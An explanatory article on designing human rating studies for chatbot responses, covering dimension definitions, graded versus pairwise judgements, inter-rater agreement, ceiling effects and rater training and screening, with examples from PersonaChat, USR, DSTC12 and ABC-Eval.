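# Human rating scales for chatbot responses: calibrating raters, choosing a judgement format, and testing whether dimensions differ

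## How people are asked to rate a chatbot

In a human evaluation of a chatbot, people read its responses or talk with it, and record how good they find the responses. These raters may be crowd workers, hired annotators, experts or ordinary users. Most studies ask them to judge several named qualities, called dimensions, one at a time. Examples are fluency (whether the response reads as natural language), consistency (whether the chatbot contradicts itself) and engagingness. Many studies also ask for a single judgement of the overall quality of the response or conversation.

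### Why conversation has no answer key

The BLEU score rates a machine translation by counting the words and short phrases it shares with a human translation. This rough method works because translation comes close to having a right answer. By 2011 chatbot researchers had borrowed it, comparing a model's response with what the human in a recorded conversation said next. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, show how this can fail with an example in which someone suggests seeing a movie. In the recorded conversation, the friend declines and wants to do something active, while the model accepts and mentions that a film about Turing is out. Both replies are sensible, but the model's reply scores 0 because they have no words in common.

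They then checked how often this matters. Volunteers from a computer science department rated how reasonable responses were in context, on a scale from 1 to 5. The test used 20 contexts with five responses each for Twitter chat, and the same number for technical help with the Ubuntu operating system. The best of the BLEU variants correlated with the human ratings at 0.36 on Twitter and 0.04 on Ubuntu, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. When the researchers split the raters at random into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95, which suggests that the raters shared a sense of quality that word overlap mostly failed to measure.

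Collecting several acceptable replies per context helps a little, but nobody can list them all. Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*, attributed this to the one-to-many nature of conversation. They judged human evaluation the most trustworthy method available, but conceded that it is slow, expensive and inconsistent. For example, the same rater may score differently depending on mood.

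Language models now do a good deal of the judging too, and their results depend heavily on the model and the task. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), a study of spoken dialogue systems, Claude Opus-5 matched the majority of five human experts on 89.3% of cases, while the experts matched one another on 77–88%. This comparison somewhat favours the model, because a majority is a steadier target than any single expert. Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, found lower agreement with four smaller models. When judging which of two flight-booking calls had gone better as a task, the best model agreed with the human majority on 64.7% of pairs, while a human rater agreed with the majority of the other raters on 84.2%. *DialFork* (2026), a benchmark for procedural errors in conversational agents, also treats its AI judge as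 needing calibration against people. All three studies assess AI judges against human ratings, so any flaws in those ratings carry over.

### A first example: PersonaChat

Much of the current practice goes back to PersonaChat, a dataset of small talk, and the evaluation that came with it. In *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) wanted to build chatbots with a stable personality. They had crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, write personas of about five short sentences ("I am a vegetarian. I like swimming."). They gave only some of their models a persona to talk from.

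For the evaluation, a worker also received a persona to play, with instructions to chat naturally and get to know the other person. The worker did not know that the partner was a model. Afterwards, the worker scored the partner from 1 to 5 on fluency, engagingness and consistency. For fluency, 1 meant "not fluent at all", 3 meant "OK" and 5 meant "extremely fluent". Engagingness had matching labels, and the instructions told workers to disregard fluency when judging it. For consistency, the worker read an example of a speaker who failed by claiming to have a dog and then claiming to have no pets. Finally, the worker saw two personas, one of which was the partner's, and picked the one that the partner had more likely been playing.

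The researchers collected 100 dialogues per model and had humans take the chatbot's place for comparison. The table gives average scores, with the standard deviation (how widely individual scores spread around the average) in brackets. Retrieval models pick a reply from a set of human-written ones, while generative models write a reply word by word.

| Partner | Fluency | Engagingness | Consistency | Persona picked correctly |
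|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.31 (1.07) | 4.25 (1.06) | 4.36 (0.92) | 95% |
| Retrieval model, with persona | 3.97 (0.94) | 3.50 (1.17) | 3.44 (1.30) | 81% |
| Retrieval model, no persona | 3.81 (1.14) | 3.88 (0.98) | 3.36 (1.37) | 59% |
| Generative model, with persona | 3.08 (1.40) | 3.13 (1.39) | 3.14 (1.26) | 72% |
| Generative model, no persona | 3.17 (1.10) | 3.18 (1.41) | 2.98 (1.45) | 51% |
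| Model built on Twitter data | 3.21 (1.54) | 1.75 (1.04) | 1.95 (1.22) | 57% |

Real people score about 4.3, so that is the practical top of the scale. With 100 dialogues and a standard deviation of 1.3, the difference between two models' averages is uncertain by roughly 0.2 points. Zhang and colleagues concluded that workers rated models with a persona as more consistent, but the gaps are within that margin, at 0.08 for the retrieval models and 0.16 for the generative ones. They acknowledged that the raters' variance obscured subtler differences. The effect is far clearer on the persona question, at 81% against 59%, where guessing would give 50%.

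Workers rated the Twitter model about as fluent as the two generative PersonaChat models but much duller, so they were not simply writing the same number three times. In most other rows, the three scores are close together. This may be because good models are good on all three measures, or because a worker's general impression influenced each score, which psychologists call the halo effect.

Researchers still use this format. In *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), participants held spoken conversations with current systems and then rated them on five dimensions, from 1 to 6. They were told to use 3 and 4 for typical performance and to reserve 5 and 6 for exceptional quality.

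### The choices behind a rating

PersonaChat settled three matters that any such study has to settle, and other researchers have settled each of them differently.

Rating methods differ in how much the rater judges at a time. PersonaChat's workers rated at the dialogue level, giving one set of scores for the whole conversation. Turn-level raters judge each response separately, which catches small faults, but repetition and contradiction only exist across turns. People also do not seem to give every turn equal weight when they judge a whole conversation. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022), crowd workers marked each response during a chat and then scored the whole chat. Marks on later turns tended to predict the final score better than marks on early ones.

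The rater can be a participant in the conversation or a third party. In PersonaChat, participants rated a partner they had just talked to. Third-party raters read a conversation they took no part in, which is cheaper and allows many people to rate the same text. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (Finch and Choi, 2020) surveyed 20 papers on open-ended chatbots published since 2018. Sixteen used third-party raters, typically showing them a single new response at the end of an existing human conversation, and only two used participants. Finch and Choi regard this reliance on third parties as a mistake, because the point of small talk is for the person in it to enjoy it, and an outsider can only guess whether they did.

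The remaining choice is the form of the rater's answer. In an invented example, a user writes that she is back from a week's hiking in Scotland and her knees hurt. The chatbot replies, "Ouch! Was it the descents? Which route did you take?" Two raters, Ann and Ben, judge how engaging the reply is.

With a yes-or-no label, Ann and Ben are asked whether the response is engaging, and both tick yes. On a graded scale from 1 to 5, Ann gives it a 5 and Ben gives it a 3. For a pairwise choice, they must pick the more engaging of this response and a second one, "Hiking is a popular activity with many health benefits", and both pick the first.

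Ann and Ben agree on the yes-or-no label and the pairwise choice for the same ten-word reply, but differ on the graded scale. The yes-or-no label hides that Ann was enthusiastic and Ben lukewarm. The graded scale records this difference, but a single score can't show whether Ben liked the reply less or is just a stricter rater. A rater's strictness is called severity, and it varies from rater to rater. Graded scales also vary between studies, and the nine papers in Finch and Choi's survey that rated fluency used four different ones, from 0–2 up to 1–10. A pairwise choice removes the effect of severity because each rater judges both responses by the same standard, but it doesn't show whether the winner is any good. The reply about the descents would beat a worse one even if both were terrible, and the same reply would lose to a wittier one.

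Smith and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate chatbots on preference, humanness and interestingness in all three forms. For preference, workers marked individual responses as engaging or not, scored the chatbot from 1 to 5 at the end of the conversation, or chose which response they would prefer in a long conversation. No method was best at telling the models apart in all three comparisons.

Studies combine these choices freely. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe HUMAINE, a present-day and much larger counterpart to PersonaChat, with 23,404 participants and 28 models. Each participant talks to two anonymous models at once, and every message goes to both. After at least three turns, they pick a winner or declare a tie on each of four dimensions and overall. Participants therefore make pairwise comparisons of whole dialogues, but the choice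 is not forced because ties are allowed.

### Agreement and reliability

There is little point in averaging two raters' answers about the same responses if those answers are unrelated. The obvious check is the percentage of responses on which the raters agree, but this percentage is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other.

Suppose two raters label 100 responses as fluent or not. Modern chatbots rarely make grammatical errors, so each rater says yes to 90. They match on 84 responses: 82 where both say yes and 2 where both say no. That looks good. But two people handing out 90 yeses each at random would both say yes 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both say no 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), for a match of 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, $P_o$, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, $P_e$, and divides by the most that anyone could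 have gained over chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.84 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.11$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. If each rater had said yes to only 50 responses and they had still matched on 84, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.68. The same effect appears in real labels. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) compares three language models as annotators. In one category nearly every answer was "false", so the models agreed on a high percentage of answers but had a low kappa.

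Kappa can also measure agreement between participants and third parties. Finch and Choi took 100 conversations from the Alexa Prize, a university chatbot competition in which users rate their own chats from 1 to 5, and one of the two researchers rated them again from the transcripts. Kappa was 0.13 on the five-point scale and 0.22 after they collapsed it into low and high. Their reported totals imply that the expert and the users agreed on about 60 conversations in the low/high version, compared with 49 expected by chance. This weak agreement fits their view that outsiders cannot reconstruct what a user felt. However, the study compared one expert with many different users, who might not have agreed with each other either.

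Plain kappa compares two raters and treats ratings of 4 and 5 as disagreeing just as much as ratings of 1 and 5. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, allows missing ratings and can weight disagreements by size. The intraclass correlation, used for numerical scores, estimates the share of total variation that comes from real differences between the things rated rather than from differences between raters or random error.

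That share is called reliability, and it differs from agreement. James (2026) points out in *Counting on Consensus* that two raters can correlate perfectly while one always scores lower, so that they rank every chatbot identically but never give the same number. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the median kappa between raters was about 0.55, yet the ratings of two random halves of the panel correlated at about 0.95, because averaging across a dozen people cancels out individual quirks. (The responses in that study ranged from randomly drawn sentences to human-written replies, which made them easier to rank.) A reliability figure therefore needs a note on whether it describes one rater or the average of many.

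James notes that the usual labels for agreement between raters, such as "moderate" and "substantial", rest on thresholds that not everyone accepts, and that low agreement can come from a vague question or a real difference of opinion as easily as from careless raters.

### Validity

Raters can agree and still measure the wrong thing. Scores are valid if they measure the quality they are named after. *SPHERE* (2025), a checklist for evaluating human-AI systems, notes that measures can be reliable without being valid.

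An extreme case is to replace the rater with a word count, which is perfectly repeatable but can relate to success differently in different settings. Züfle and colleagues tried something close to this as a baseline. In recorded conversations between strangers, they took pairs in which the participants had found one conversation clearly successful and the other clearly not, and picking the longer transcript identified the successful one 83.2% of the time. In the flight-booking calls, the shorter call was the more successful one, as a task, in 65.0% of pairs. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) makes the general point that an instrument valid in one context may not be valid in another, so researchers have to check its validity again each time they use it in a new one.

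When raters score several dimensions, validity also requires that scores with different names measure different things. Psychologists call this discriminant validity. PersonaChat's consistency score should fall when a speaker claims to own a dog in one message and to have no pets in the next, but not when the speaker is merely boring. The Twitter model scored 1.95 for consistency and 1.75 for engagingness. It may well have contradicted itself constantly, but the averages would look much the same if workers had been bored and given it low scores on every dimension.

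## Defining a dimension and wording its question

Raters given only the word "consistency" have to guess what it covers, and scoring by general impression is easiest. They can therefore start confusing dimensions before they read any responses. A usable dimension needs a definition with clear limits, a stated unit (one response or the whole conversation) and a description of what the points on the scale look like. The responses also have to differ on it, which depends on the chatbots rather than the wording.

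### Twenty-one names

In their 2020 survey, Finch and Choi found 16 papers that had people rate chatbots on named dimensions. Together these papers used 21 names, 11 of which appeared in only one paper each. Informativeness appeared in four papers. Fluency, the most common, appeared in nine, which rated it on the four different scales already mentioned.

The papers also meant different things by fluency, so rescaling their scores would not make them comparable. Lin and colleagues (2019) asked whether the response was understandable, while Luo and colleagues (2018) asked whether each sentence had correct grammar. "Me want pizza" is understandable but ungrammatical, so it would pass only the first test. Li and Sun (2018) asked whether a reply was fluent and grammatical but called this consistency, which PersonaChat used to mean not contradicting oneself. Coherence could mean either that a single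 response was relevant to the input or that a whole dialogue contained nothing irrelevant or illogical.

Finch and Choi compared the definitions and merged the names into eight dimensions: grammaticality, relevance, informativeness, emotional understanding, engagingness, consistency, proactivity and overall quality. The list is tidier, but some definitions still combine two things. Grammaticality covers "grammatical and semantic errors", and engagingness requires a response to be engaging and to fulfil the user's goals. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021), another survey, rejected overall quality as a criterion because it is vague and overlaps with all the others.

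Evaluation criteria still vary. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on text generation, of which dialogue was the largest group. To sort the papers' criteria, they had to add six categories to an existing taxonomy of 111. They used only the criteria's names, not their definitions, so they would have missed cases like Li and Sun's.

### What raters need to be told

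*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024), a study of AI judges, contains five wordings of one dimension, grammaticality. The shortest is whether the text "is grammatical", with no definition of the term. A fuller version covers errors of vocabulary and syntax, "regardless of its content and meaning". Another lists typical errors, such as wrong tenses and misspellings, and another describes individual scores, such as 4 for a few minor errors. The phrase about content and meaning is probably the most useful addition for keeping dimensions separate, because it makes clear that grammatical nonsense should get full marks.

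*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form for recording how an evaluation was run, has researchers state whether a criterion concerns only the form of the output, and whether raters judge the output by itself or relative to the input. Raters need to see the user's message to judge relevance, but they can judge fluency from the reply alone. Researchers also record whether more of the quality is always better. More proactivity may not always be better, because a chatbot that keeps introducing topics will annoy a user who is halfway through a story. Averaging proactivity with the other scores rewards this behaviour.

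*Long-term Control for Dialogue Generation* (Ramakrishnan, Narangodage and colleagues, 2022) has a good example of a full set of instructions. The models played customers talking to a service agent and had to use certain words in the conversation. Raters scored five dimensions from 1 to 5, each labelled as applying to a single utterance or to the whole conversation. For every dimension, the instructions described points 1, 3 and 5 with examples. If the agent asks for an account ID, "I can't get my promo code" scores 1 for relevance, "No" scores 3 and an actual account number scores 5.

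Raters judged relevance by how well a reply fit the message before it, and coherence by how well all the customer's replies fit together. One method, which reused replies from old conversations, averaged 3.63 for relevance but 2.82 for coherence. Real human conversations scored 4.83 for relevance and 4.92 for coherence, so the gap was not simply due to raters being stricter about coherence. A single question about whether the replies "made sense" could not have shown that this method's main problem was how the replies fit together across the conversation.

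Wording that looks clear to its author may still confuse raters, so it is worth testing. ACUTE-Eval, a 2019 method for choosing between two conversations, selected its questions by testing several phrasings.

### How USR's questions were made

*USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) describes this kind of testing in some detail. Mehri and Eskenazi were building an automatic dialogue metric and needed human ratings to check it against. Other researchers have since used the same ratings to test AI judges.

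Mehri and Eskenazi took 60 conversation excerpts from PersonaChat and 60 from Topical-Chat, a dataset of conversations based on supplied facts. Each excerpt came with five or six possible next responses, some written by people and some by models. Six dialogue researchers did the rating, with three scoring each response. Mehri and Eskenazi decided against crowd workers, partly because the instructions were long and they wanted the raters to discuss the instructions.

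In a pilot, each rater scored 30 responses drawn from five excerpts. Mehri and Eskenazi calculated agreement on each question, held a meeting and revised the instructions. They changed "Maintains Context" from a two-point question to a three-point one. The new instructions reserve the middle score for a response that acknowledges the conversation only in a limited way and shifts the topic. In one of their examples, a speaker says that an actor was awesome in a drama, and the response is "yeah. do you like jon hamm?" Sensible raters could easily disagree about this response if they could only answer yes or no.

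The table shows the final questions and the agreement in the full study, measured as the average correlation between pairs of raters.

| Dimension | What raters judged | Scale | Agreement, Topical-Chat | Agreement, PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | Can one tell what the speaker means? | 0–1 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Natural | Would a person naturally say this? | 1–3 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Maintains Context | Is it a valid continuation? | 1–3 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
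| Interesting | Is it dull or interesting? | 1–3 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Uses Knowledge | Does it use the supplied fact well? | 0–1 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Overall Quality | What is the overall impression? | 1–5 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Mehri and Eskenazi report agreement only for the full study, so it is unclear how much the third point on "Maintains Context" helped. Raters agreed well on "Uses Knowledge", where they mostly had to check whether the fact was there. "Interesting" is harder to rate consistently because some people like football and others don't. The instructions therefore used a deliberately rigid definition that gives a 3 to any response presenting an interesting fact. This probably improved agreement, but it also made the dimension differ from what a reader would ordinarily call interesting.

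On Topical-Chat, raters agreed most about overall quality, although the instructions for rating it were the loosest. Mehri and Eskenazi suggest that ambiguity in the separate qualities matters less when people give an overall impression. The scale may also have helped. It has five points, and average scores for the different kinds of response ranged from 2.29 to 4.80, so raters had plenty of variation to agree on.

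The instructions also use one example to separate "Natural" from "Maintains Context". A speaker who has been asked about star signs says their religion has none, and the reply is that it's funny the Soviet Union sent a spacecraft to Venus. The instructions give this reply as an example of a 3 for "Natural" and a 1 for "Maintains Context". "Understandable" and "Natural" are less clearly separate, since the instructions use the same confusing reply ("yeah it was back in 1975") as an example of the lowest score on both.

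### Three awkward replies

Replies that are good in one way and bad in another are an easy way to test a set of definitions. The three examples below are invented.

A chatbot mentions that it has never been to Scotland. The user says it should go, and it answers, "I'd love to! It rained on all three of my previous trips." The reply is fluent but contradicts the chatbot's previous turn. A rater using PersonaChat's definitions would mark down consistency but not fluency. A rater using Finch and Choi's definitions might also mark down grammaticality, because a contradiction could count as a semantic error. USR has no question about contradictions. Its closest question is "Maintains Context", on which one careful rater could give the reply a 1 because it hardly seems a valid continuation, and another could give it a 3 because it fits that score's description of being on topic and strongly acknowledging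 what came before.

Another chatbot answers everything with "That sounds nice." It is consistent, because it makes no claims that it could contradict. It should lose marks for engagingness and informativeness, and in USR for "Interesting". But USR raters would probably also mark it down on "Maintains Context", because the description of a 2 includes responses that refer to the conversation in a generic way. Dull replies therefore tend to lower both "Interesting" and "Maintains Context", so some of the correlation between the two comes from the instructions and would appear even if every rater followed them perfectly.

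In the last example, a user writes, "My mum died last night. How many days can I take off work?" The chatbot correctly states the number of days in the company's policy and adds nothing. The answer is relevant and informative, but cold. Raters could mark it down on Finch and Choi's emotional understanding dimension, which requires an appropriate reaction to the user's emotional state. It is less clear how they should score it on the engagingness dimension, because they would have to decide whether the user's goal was information or comfort. USR's raters could mark the coldness down only under "Natural" or overall quality, so people reading the scores wouldn't know what had gone wrong.

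### When every response passes

Even a well-worded question can't distinguish between chatbots if they all get the top score. This is called a ceiling effect. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2024) give an extreme example in *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation*. Three raters from their lab read 100 dialogues from SODA, a dataset generated with GPT-3.5. They gave each dialogue yes-or-no labels for fluency (correct writing with no grammatical errors), coherence (no contradictions) and common sense. None of them found a fluency problem in any dialogue.

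The raters all answered "yes" to the fluency question every time, so kappa is undefined. Observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 1, which makes kappa zero divided by zero. Correlation is also undefined because the ratings don't vary. The eight AI judges in the study scored 97–100% accuracy on fluency, but a judge that always answered "yes" without reading would have scored 100%.

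Coherence still varied, and 12 of the 100 dialogues failed on it. In one of them, a speaker wants to move back to their home country, then assures their partner that they won't be in different countries, then invites the partner to visit them there. The raters labelled it fluent but incoherent and gave it 2 out of 5 overall. Mendonça and his co-authors concluded that chatbot evaluations should focus on coherence and common sense, since fluency and relevance no longer distinguish current systems.

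This seems right for short English dialogues like these, which averaged four turns, though the study is small. Even with no errors in 100 dialogues, the true error rate could be as high as 3%. A ceiling also depends on which systems are being compared. In the customer-service study, Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that a model with the required words simply added to its input scored 4.87 for fluency, against 4.88 for real customers. The same two differed clearly on diversity, at 3.42 and 4.80. But the fluency question was still worth including in that study, because another method scored only 1.70. It forced the required words into its replies and produced sentences like "Myvalid credit card make me purchase minute".

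Raters also look unreliable when almost every response gets the top score. In USR, raters marked the response as not understandable in about a third of ratings on Topical-Chat but only roughly 4% on PersonaChat, and agreement was 0.51 on Topical-Chat and 0.30 on PersonaChat. Mehri and Eskenazi explain that the few failures on PersonaChat depended on what a rater knew, such as that "cod" stands for the video game Call of Duty. With so few failures, a handful of these cases is enough to lower the correlation between raters.

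Scores can also cluster at the bottom of the scale. In the expert's scores for the Alexa Prize conversations, Finch and Choi found that emotional understanding, which their chatbot did not attempt, averaged between 1.00 and 1.33 out of 5 at every level of overall quality. Consistency averaged 4.77 or above. Because the scores on both dimensions varied so little, Finch and Choi rightly drew no conclusion about whether either one matters to users.

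Researchers seem to have noticed the problem with fluency. Yang and colleagues report that the use of fluency in human evaluations of dialogue declined sharply between 2020 and 2025, which they attribute to better models. They also found that AI judges' fluency scores tend to correlate weakly with human scores, with a median correlation near or below 0.4. They take this as a weakness of the judges, but it could be partly because scores are bunched near the top of the scale.

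### Trustworthy, skilled, talented, capable

One way to escape the ceiling is to ask raters about other qualities. In the twelfth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC12), a research competition, teams built AI judges to predict human ratings of whole conversations. The organisers wanted to go beyond coherence and fluency (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*). They chose ten dimensions: empathy, trust, skill, talent, capability, relevance, non-repetition, proactivity, curiosity and overall quality. The selection follows a questionnaire from *Back to Principles* (Zhang, Sedoc and Levina, 2024), which matched dimensions already in use to concepts from linguistics.

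For four of the dimensions, raters judged whether their conversational partner "seems" trustworthy, skilled, talented or capable, with no further definition. The organisers gave their baseline AI judge different wording. Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues entered the competition without the raters' instructions and wrote their own definitions (*Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation*, 2025).

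| Dimension | Raters' wording | Baseline judge's wording | Elizabeth and colleagues' wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Seems trustworthy | Seems trustworthy | Sincere, reliable and honest |
| Skill | Seems skilled | Shows competence in the subject, with accurate and relevant information | Carries out the task accurately, clearly and appropriately |
| Talent | Seems talented | Shows talent in the subject, with accurate and relevant information | Handles the conversation naturally or intelligently |
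| Capability | Seems capable | Seems capable in interacting with the user | Meets the user's needs and the purpose of the conversation |

Trust and skill are separable in theory. For example, a chatbot that admits it doesn't know the train times is trustworthy but not much use. Using the word "seems" in the question makes the two a little harder to separate, because a chatbot that invents a plausible timetable may seem both trustworthy and skilled to a rater who doesn't check.

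Raters may struggle to distinguish skill, talent and capability. In ordinary English, skill is learned and talent is innate, but a rater cannot tell which a bot has after chatting with it for 15 turns. The baseline's definitions of skill and talent differ by one word. Elizabeth and colleagues did find three different meanings, but it is hard to think of a conversation that carries out the task accurately and appropriately without meeting the user's needs. Questionnaire designers sometimes include near-synonyms on purpose and add up the answers to measure one trait more reliably. These three questions could sensibly be used that way, but the competition treated them as separate dimensions. Only the raters' scores can show whether they distinguish the three anyway.

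The empathy question was "Do you think your conversational partner had genuine empathy?" A rater who believes that software has no feelings has to say no, however kind the chatbot was to the grieving user. The non-repetition question was "How repetitive was this chatbot?", so a high answer means a low score on the dimension. The organisers suspected that some teams had scored certain dimensions backwards "in the absence of consistent definitions".

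The scales were inconsistent as well. Elizabeth and colleagues found that trust ran from 0 to 5 in the training data and from 1 to 5 in the test data, while empathy ran from 1 to 12 and from 1 to 10 respectively. Relevance supposedly ran from 0 to 100 in the training data, but most of its scores lay between 6 and 10. It looks as if someone had merged answers from two different scales. To get more training data, the team also matched the dimensions of older datasets to those of DSTC12, a process they call entirely subjective. They paired "consistent" with trust, "likeable" with empathy and "error recovery" with skill.

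In the official results, the AI judges' scores for overall quality correlated with the human ratings at 0.31 to 0.38. For skill, the correlations were all negative, from −0.10 to −0.22. Vague definitions are a likely reason, but there are other possible ones. The rules limited teams to small models, with fewer than 13 billion parameters, and the test set had only 120 conversations. The judges also rated one of the chatbots, Mistral, much higher than the human participants did, which the organisers could not explain.

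## Training and screening raters

Some raters will misread even a well-worded question, and others will only skim it. Researchers can calibrate raters, or make their scores comparable, by adjusting the scores statistically after collecting them, but most start earlier by training raters and screening some out.

Suppose a researcher wants raters to mark every reply in which a chatbot contradicts itself. She writes a guideline that defines a contradiction and gives worked examples. One borderline example is "I love dogs" followed later by "I can't keep a dog in my flat", which is not a contradiction. Raters then practise on conversations she has already labelled, and see where their answers differ from hers and why. They must reach a pass mark on the last practice conversation before they rate the real ones, where she has hidden a few items with known answers to check that they are still paying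 attention.

Feedback helps raters who misunderstood the guideline, but it won't improve the ratings of those who click at random to get paid.

### ABC-Eval's training sessions

*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) describes its rater training in unusual detail. In the paper's method, ABC-Eval, third-party raters read a conversation and give each chatbot turn yes-or-no labels for behaviours such as insulting the user or contradicting itself. Finch, Finch and Choi divided 16 behaviours into eight tasks and gave each task its own training session.

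A training session has three conversations, in the same interface as the real work. The rater labels each of the first two without help, then sees every turn they got wrong, with an explanation. The third is the screening test. To pass, a rater must make mistakes on fewer than two turns for the tasks on antisocial and uninterpretable replies, and on fewer than three for the other six tasks.

Finch and colleagues edited the practice conversations because unedited ones would test raters poorly. Chatbots rarely insult anyone, so a rater who never chose "antisocial" would still label almost every real turn correctly. The researchers listed cases that should and shouldn't count for each label, concentrating on turns that raters had got wrong in earlier pilots. They then heavily rewrote real chatbot conversations, mostly by inserting turns, until every case on the list appeared. The written guidelines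 also include cases that almost qualify for a label. For example, replying "You're crazy" to someone who thinks pizza is the best food is not antisocial, but calling the user's friend annoying is.

There is little evidence that the training improved agreement. In the first pilot, raters had to keep track of four to nine labels at once, and Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.18. Splitting the work into smaller tasks seems to have helped: among raters with graduate-level education, alpha rose from 0.39 to 0.50. The third pilot introduced training, with four undergraduates as raters. They tended to improve from one practice conversation to the next, but alpha on the conversations they then labelled was 0.43 for all four and 0.45 for those who had passed the training. Because all four had been trained, this comparison tests the effect of the pass mark, not of the training, and the researchers considered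 the pilot too small to show whether the difference was meaningful.

The exam had a much larger effect on who could do the work. The team offered five conversations to students, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, and workers whom the annotation company SurgeHQ had picked for their good record on past projects. After two weeks, only the SurgeHQ workers had finished all eight tasks. Too few students took part, and too few Mechanical Turk workers passed the training. The SurgeHQ workers earned about $20 an hour, twice the rate of the other two groups, so pay may have affected the pass rates as much as ability did.

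### Practice batches in 2026

In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied what makes a spoken chatbot sound artificial. They asked 36 graduate students in artificial intelligence to score recordings from 1 (strongly machine-like) to 5 (strongly human-like) on 18 dimensions, such as rhythm and the use of fillers like "um". Before starting, the students read the guidelines and practised on several batches of five recordings, spending 20–30 minutes on each batch. Under the guidelines, they had to judge each dimension independently, even if they were sure who was speaking, and give a 3 if the recording offered no evidence either way.

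Three experts then reviewed the scores and changed 29% of them, by about two points on average. On a five-point scale, a change of that size can turn "somewhat human" into "somewhat machine-like", so the practice had not taught the students to score as the experts did.

It is less clear that the experts were right. Unlike the students, they knew which speakers were machines, which makes it easy to hear a machine-like accent. Li and colleagues defend the revisions by showing that a model trained on the revised scores distinguished humans from machines 96% of the time, up from 88%. But accuracy would also have risen if the experts had let knowing which speakers were machines influence their scores.

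Repeated calibration does not guarantee that raters will agree. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts rated how well people handled conflict and managed projects in conversation. After several rounds of calibration, kappa between two experts was only 0.45–0.64.

### Checks hidden in the live task

The simplest hidden check is an item that tells the rater which answer to select. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) included three of these in every 30 social media posts, and the researchers discarded a rater's answers for the set if the rater failed two. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, used about ten checks per 100 comments in the qualifying test and three per 100 in the main round, with a pass mark of 80%. One rater was excluded for getting two out of three right, which is harsh, because with three checks a single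 mistake means failure.

The researchers in that study also dropped a rater who passed the checks but barely agreed with the others on one of the two questions (average kappa 0.13). Passing showed that this rater was reading the comments, but a careful reader could still have misunderstood the question or held an unusual opinion. Removing raters because they disagree raises agreement whether or not they were wrong.

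Language models can now pass attention checks. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowd workers passed a check designed to be easy to spot, even though the researchers had filtered participants beforehand, run several pilots and offered a bonus for passing. The language models Gemma3 and o3-mini both passed. A worker who pasted the task into a chatbot might therefore have looked more attentive than one who did it themselves.

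Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had paid crowd workers for written answers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers that came from a language model, usually because of the writing style. Ratings on a five-point scale can't be screened this way. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* told participants not to use AI, blocked known AI browser agents and flagged anyone who copied the text of a post, but conceded that no protocol can rule out AI use.

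### A deliberately broken chatbot

Checks with known answers can also miss raters who score everything highly, because those raters pass whenever the check is a good conversation. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Ji, Graham and colleagues, 2022) reports that many crowd workers try giving high scores to everything. The researchers also wanted workers to rate conversations they had just had themselves, so nobody could prepare the correct scores in advance.

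One study screened raters by including a deliberately bad chatbot. It picked a random reply from old conversations and replaced some of the words with words from elsewhere. When asked how it was, it answered, "I do not have a job. I have broken have a job." Each Mechanical Turk worker talked to six chatbots in random order, including the bad one, and sent each at least ten messages. Workers were not told that one of the chatbots was broken.

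After each conversation, the worker rated seven statements, such as "The conversation with the chatbot was interesting", on a continuous scale from "strongly disagree" (0) to "strongly agree" (100). The researchers then compared the worker's scores for the broken chatbot with those for the other five, and discarded all of that worker's ratings if the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level. The test does not depend on how strict a worker is or which of the real chatbots the worker prefers.

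The study had three runs. Workers chose their own topics in the first two, but in the third they had to talk about a sentence from the chatbot's persona.

| Run | Workers | Passed | Minutes per conversation (passed) | Minutes per conversation (failed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 249 | 173 (69.5%) | 6.53 | 7.04 |
| Repeat of first run | 248 | 139 (56.0%) | 6.87 | 7.58 |
| Assigned topic | 248 | 171 (69.0%) | 6.60 | 6.70 |

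Between 30% and 44% of workers did not rate a chatbot that spoke gibberish as clearly worse than the others. In every run, these workers took slightly longer than those who passed this check, so a filter on speed would have missed them. But they wrote less, with a median of 48 words per conversation, compared with 63 for those who passed.

Some of the workers who failed may have been careful. The three worst real chatbots averaged below 30 out of 100 in the first run, so a worker who talked to several of them might have seen little difference between them and the broken one. Pay could also have contributed to the failures, since workers received $0.99 for six conversations whether or not they passed, or roughly $1.50 an hour at the reported times.

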